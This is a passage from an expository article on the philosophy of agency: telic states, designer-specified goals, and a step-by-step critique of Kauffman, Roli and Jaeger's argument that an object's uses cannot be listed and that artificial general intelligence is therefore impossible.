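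Telic states can also leave out information that an agent needs to choose its actions. In the three-cell corridor, let the goal be the total valence so far, with −1 for touching a wall and −1 for a turn. The experiences "touch wall, turn" and "turn, turn" both total −2, so they belong to the same telic state. A step is certain to succeed after the first, but after the second it succeeds with probability 2/3 if the agent began in a random state. An agent that remembered only its telic state could not tell when stepping was safe. In 2025, Amir and colleagues acknowledged that this grouping loses information and need not have the Markov property. An agent therefore needs predictive states, which record what can happen next, as well as telic states, which record how good an experience is.

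### Goals about the world outside the agent

The three approaches fix different things in advance.

| | De Blanc's translation | Valences | Telic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Actions, sensations and a utility function on the old model | Interactions and their valences | Actions, observations and, for each goal, a preference over experiences |
| What can change | The states in the agent's model | Any model or category the agent builds | The telic states, when the goal changes |
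| Can the goal concern the outside world? | Yes, if the translation succeeds | Only through what the agent does and senses | Only as far as experiences reflect the world |

Amir and colleagues (2023) concede that their framework "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining actions and observations. They suggest that goals may also shape actions and observations, but do not model how. They also assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment. The goal would still apply if that model changed, as valences would, because it refers only to experiences.

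A preference over whole experiences can still express more than valences can. Suppose the designer knows that the corridor agent starts in cell 1, facing east. The set $\Phi$ could then contain every experience that would leave the agent in cell 3, which includes "step, step" but not "step, step, turn, step, step". An agent that preferred these experiences would go to the east end and stay there. Valences on single interactions could not express this goal, because the agent arrives at either end through the same interaction, a successful step.

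But $\Phi$ matches the goal only while the designer's map is correct. If someone put the agent in cell 3, facing west, "step, step" would take it to the west end and still count as success. If the corridor had a fourth cell, the agent would stop one cell short. The designer used a list of states to write the goal but didn't give the agent that list. De Blanc's agent has the old model and can try to translate from it, whereas this one could not discover that its goal was about the east end.

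## The argument that possible actions cannot be listed in advance

Almost every model described so far starts with a fixed set of actions, observations or interactions. The possible histories then form a complete state space, so anyone who thinks that a living agent has no such space must show that nobody could list everything the agent might do or notice.

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues have tried to show that possible actions cannot be listed in advance. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can open a can of paint, wedge a door closed or scrape putty off a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. In 1265 nobody could have used it to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what people will do with it in the next thousand years.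 Kauffman and Roli conclude that the number of uses is "indefinite".

### From evolution to agents

The argument was first about evolution. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, start from the fact that physicists can define a system's phase space (the physics term for state space) before they work out what the system will do. They can do this even if the number of particles varies, because any new particle is of a known kind and the space for $n$ particles has $6n$ dimensions, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum.

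Longo and colleagues argue that the quantities that matter in evolution are functions, such as pumping blood or hearing, and that new functions keep appearing. For example, water got into the lungs of some lungfish, and the resulting sac of air and water could evolve into a swim bladder, which controls buoyancy. A worm might then evolve to live only in swim bladders. The bladder makes the worm's evolution possible without causing it, which they call enablement. Before swim bladders existed, nobody could have listed this way of life. They conclude that we do not know what can happen in evolution, let alone what will, so we cannot write equations of motion for it.

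Kauffman and Roli also stress that the universe will never pass through all its possible states. There are $20^{200}$, or about $10^{260}$, possible proteins made of 200 amino acids. They imagine that each of the universe's $10^{80}$ particles makes one protein every $10^{-43}$ seconds. At that rate, making every protein once would take about $10^{120}$ times the age of the universe (Kauffman and Roli give $10^{37}$ times). Most of these proteins will therefore never exist, but we can still specify them all as the strings of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20. Longo and colleagues accept that glass, similarly, never passes through all its possible arrangements, even though these belong to one stable phase space.

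Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the argument to agents. (This is Johannes Jaeger, not the Jaeger of the probability clock.) An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts on its corners, and nobody could deduce the last use from the other two. The argument has seven steps:

1. What an object can be used for depends on the user's goals and abilities and on what else is around, all of which change.
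2. So nobody can complete a list of its uses.
3. The uses have no order, and nobody can deduce one from another.
4. A program can find only what its designer put into its ontology, or what follows from that.
5. So no program can find new uses in general.
6. Organisms do find new uses.
7. So organisms do things that no computer can, and artificial general intelligence is impossible on a computer.

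### What "cannot be listed" could mean

Step 1 is true of affordances in general, but step 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot write the list now, that no algorithm could produce it, or that there is no fact about what belongs on it.

We clearly cannot list all possible actions now, and at times Kauffman and his colleagues claim little more. A complete list may still exist even if no human can write it. In response to Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the whole future, Kauffman and Roli say they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". Longo and colleagues likewise call the notions they use "epistemic", meaning that they concern what we can know.

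Showing that no algorithm could list the uses of a screwdriver would take a proof. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no algorithm can list exactly those programs that run forever. But such proofs require an exact definition of the set, and nobody has defined "use of a screwdriver" exactly. Longo and colleagues argue instead that no algorithm can list the uses because they have no order. This doesn't follow, because a list can be in an arbitrary order. A program could print every string of English letters and spaces, shortest first, and the printout would eventually include every use that anyone will ever describe in English, although the program could not distinguish the uses from the nonsense. Kauffman and Roli object that the names of future uses do not exist yet, but the program needs only the existing letters to print those names.

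They also argue that set theory does not apply to the uses of objects, because nobody can prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses. But under the axiom they cite, two sets are identical if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can find out that they do. Mathematicians have no difficulty treating the programs that run forever as a set.

The conclusion that no complete state set exists, even for the modeller, follows only if there is no fact about which possible actions belong on the list. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) come close to saying there is no such fact. They hold that an organism's goals, actions and affordances continually create one another, so evolution has no predefined set of possibilities to explore.

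Bugbee (2007), in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, rejects Kauffman's earlier arguments for this conclusion but finds a better one in the work of the philosopher Charles Peirce. However many points someone marks on a line, there is room for more. Peirce held that a true continuum contains no points until something picks them out, whereas standard mathematics treats a line as a set of points that are already there. If uses are like points on Peirce's continuum, we cannot properly speak of "all the uses" of an object, because each use appears only when someone approaches the object with a particular purpose. This argument would establish the strongest claim, but only for those who accept Peirce's view of possibility.

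Van der Merwe raises a further difficulty in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*. Kauffman treats possibilities as real, so something should determine which things are possible. Natural law cannot do this, because Kauffman holds that evolution is not bound by it, and neither can our intuitions, because our minds are products of evolution. If nothing determines what is possible, then imaginary creatures such as flying spaghetti monsters are as possible as real organs such as swim bladders.

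### Movements and physical states

Step 3 is correct that "paperweight" does not imply "coconut cracker", but both uses follow from the engine block's weight, hardness and shape. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could deduce the second use if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They count supplying these facts as putting the answer in beforehand. But the rule about corners mentions neither engine blocks nor coconuts, so it would also yield uses for anvils and kerbstones that the programmer never considered.

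They grant that a program can combine given parts without limit, as a child can with LEGO bricks. With a cutter and sticky tape, however, the child can give the parts any shape, and nobody can list the components in advance. But cutting and taping are also sequences of movements. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and ten times a second each joint can turn either way or stay still. In ten seconds the arm can move in $3^{700}$, or about $10^{334}$, ways. These include everything it could do with a screwdriver in that time, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The list would not help the robot, because it does not separate useful movements from useless ones. But a new use for the screwdriver would add no movements to the list, while a new body would. The argument is therefore stronger for evolution, which keeps producing new limbs and senses, than for one agent with a fixed body.

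Even new bodies consist of particles, though, and Bugbee points out that the positions and momenta of all the particles in a biosphere form an enormous but easily described space. We can describe a system's possible states even when we cannot predict its path through them. For example, we may not know when a dripping tap will drip next, but we know that the drops will be water.

Bugbee makes the same point about one of Kauffman's own models, a molecule of 100 magnets that can each point up or down. The molecule has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, configurations. If every set of configurations counts as a property, there are $2^{2^{100}}$ properties, a number with about $4 \times 10^{29}$ digits. No computer could go through them all, but the description "any set of strings of 100 zeros and ones" covers every one.

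Kauffman and Roli reply that physics is the wrong level of description. A heart exists because of what it does for an organism, and we have to look at the organism to see this. That is a good point about explanation, but a state space can contain a beating heart without explaining what hearts are for. If the physical description is complete, so is the set of states. An agent would still have to find its own categories, because a list of particle positions doesn't identify which things are food or tools.

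### Finding some uses without finding all

Step 4 overlooks what a program can learn from its input. A robot's output depends on its input as well as its code, and that input comes from the world and may reflect things the designer never considered. Drescher's program, for example, built items to represent unseen objects, and these items were not logical combinations of its sensor readings. Roli and colleagues answer a similar objection about deep learning by saying that an algorithm and its training implicitly fix what the algorithm can find, but in that sense an animal's genes and body also fix what the animal can find.

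In *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), Roli and Kauffman describe a robot that gains an unplanned affordance. The robot sweeps a floor that has bumps near its charging sockets. It hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, which helps it reach the sockets quickly. A simple learner that favoured quick routes to a socket could exploit the dent without a concept of dents.

Step 5 is plausible if it means that no program can find every use, but no organism can either. To show that a program cannot find any new uses, Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this matters. If opening the coconut takes several steps, the robot cannot tell whether it is getting closer, so they call its success "blind luck over some unknown time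 scale".

How much luck a robot needs depends on the feedback it gets. Suppose the task takes five steps, with ten options at each and only one of them right. A robot that guesses at random needs 100,000 attempts on average if it learns only whether the whole sequence worked, but only 50 guesses if it can recognise each correct step. General knowledge about hard objects would help too. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* (2022) suggests that people imagine untried uses by drawing on memories of how actions and perceptions go together, and that such insights must be computable from those memories. The paper assumes this without proving it, but the assumption is no less reasonable than its denial.

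Step 6 is true of people, and of the New Caledonian crows that solve problems with improvised tools. The evidence is weaker for bacteria. Roli and colleagues think bacteria must also have some of this ability, because more complex behaviour evolved from theirs. The swim bladder is a poor example because it arose through variation and selection, without any lungfish discovering a new use for its wet lung. If that process counts as finding a new use, a robot's blind trial and error should count too.

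### From unlisted uses to uncomputable behaviour

Jaeger and colleagues support step 7 with a regress argument. They argue that an algorithm operates in a "small world" where all problems are well defined, whereas an organism lives in a "large world" and must first work out what is relevant. If it did this by searching, it would need another search to decide what to search, and so on. They conclude that organisms do not find out what is relevant by an algorithm, although algorithms can imitate parts of the process. But the regress would also apply to organisms unless something they did not choose, such as an inherited body, stopped it, and a designer can give a program a starting point in the same way.

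Roli and colleagues also concede that modellers can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, though they will never finish doing so. Every model therefore misses some behaviour, but there need not be a behaviour that every model misses, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. An agent that keeps revising its own categories would fit this description well.

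Other researchers have questioned such impossibility claims. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that a related argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith establishes only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that proofs of undecidability in physics concern mathematical models that rely on some form of infinity, and that nobody has proved that anything in nature is undecidable. They also distinguish events that we cannot predict because we lack information from events that no algorithm could predict. They are sympathetic to the idea that some cognition is not algorithmic, but treat it as a conjecture.

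*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* (2023) raises a different objection, from enactivism. It argues that by treating information as having meaning, Kauffman and Roli bring back the mental content that many enactivists want to do without.

### The prediction about artificial intelligence

Roli and colleagues thought algorithms could not fully capture mathematical discovery, among other things. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms looking for the light switches, and wrote that such insight "is not algorithmic".

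In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems, some of them famous. This refutes the idea that solving such problems takes something computers lack.

In principle, a program that checked every string of symbols could eventually find any proof that exists, so the practical question was always speed. A defender of the argument could reply that a proof only draws out what the axioms already contain, much as Roli and colleagues call a chess program's surprising moves "simple combinatorics". But that reply would also apply to Wiles's proof, so mathematics would never have been an example of going beyond a fixed ontology.

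The results do not refute the claim that uses cannot be listed, or the claim that only organisms have goals of their own, because mathematicians had already posed these problems and judged them worth solving. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves. In a July 2026 interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*), he still saw the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

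Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's actions do not come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that historicity is just memory, which language models have in their weights and in the text they are processing. This answers only part of the argument, because Roli and colleagues also mean that an organism continually rebuilds its own parts, which a language model does not do.

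It is less clear why a system must rebuild itself to find a new use for a screwdriver. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system is a true agent or a sophisticated imitation. They prefer their account because they think it explains more about living things. But if the prediction allows for perfect imitations, it concerns only what an AI system is, and nothing the system does could refute it.
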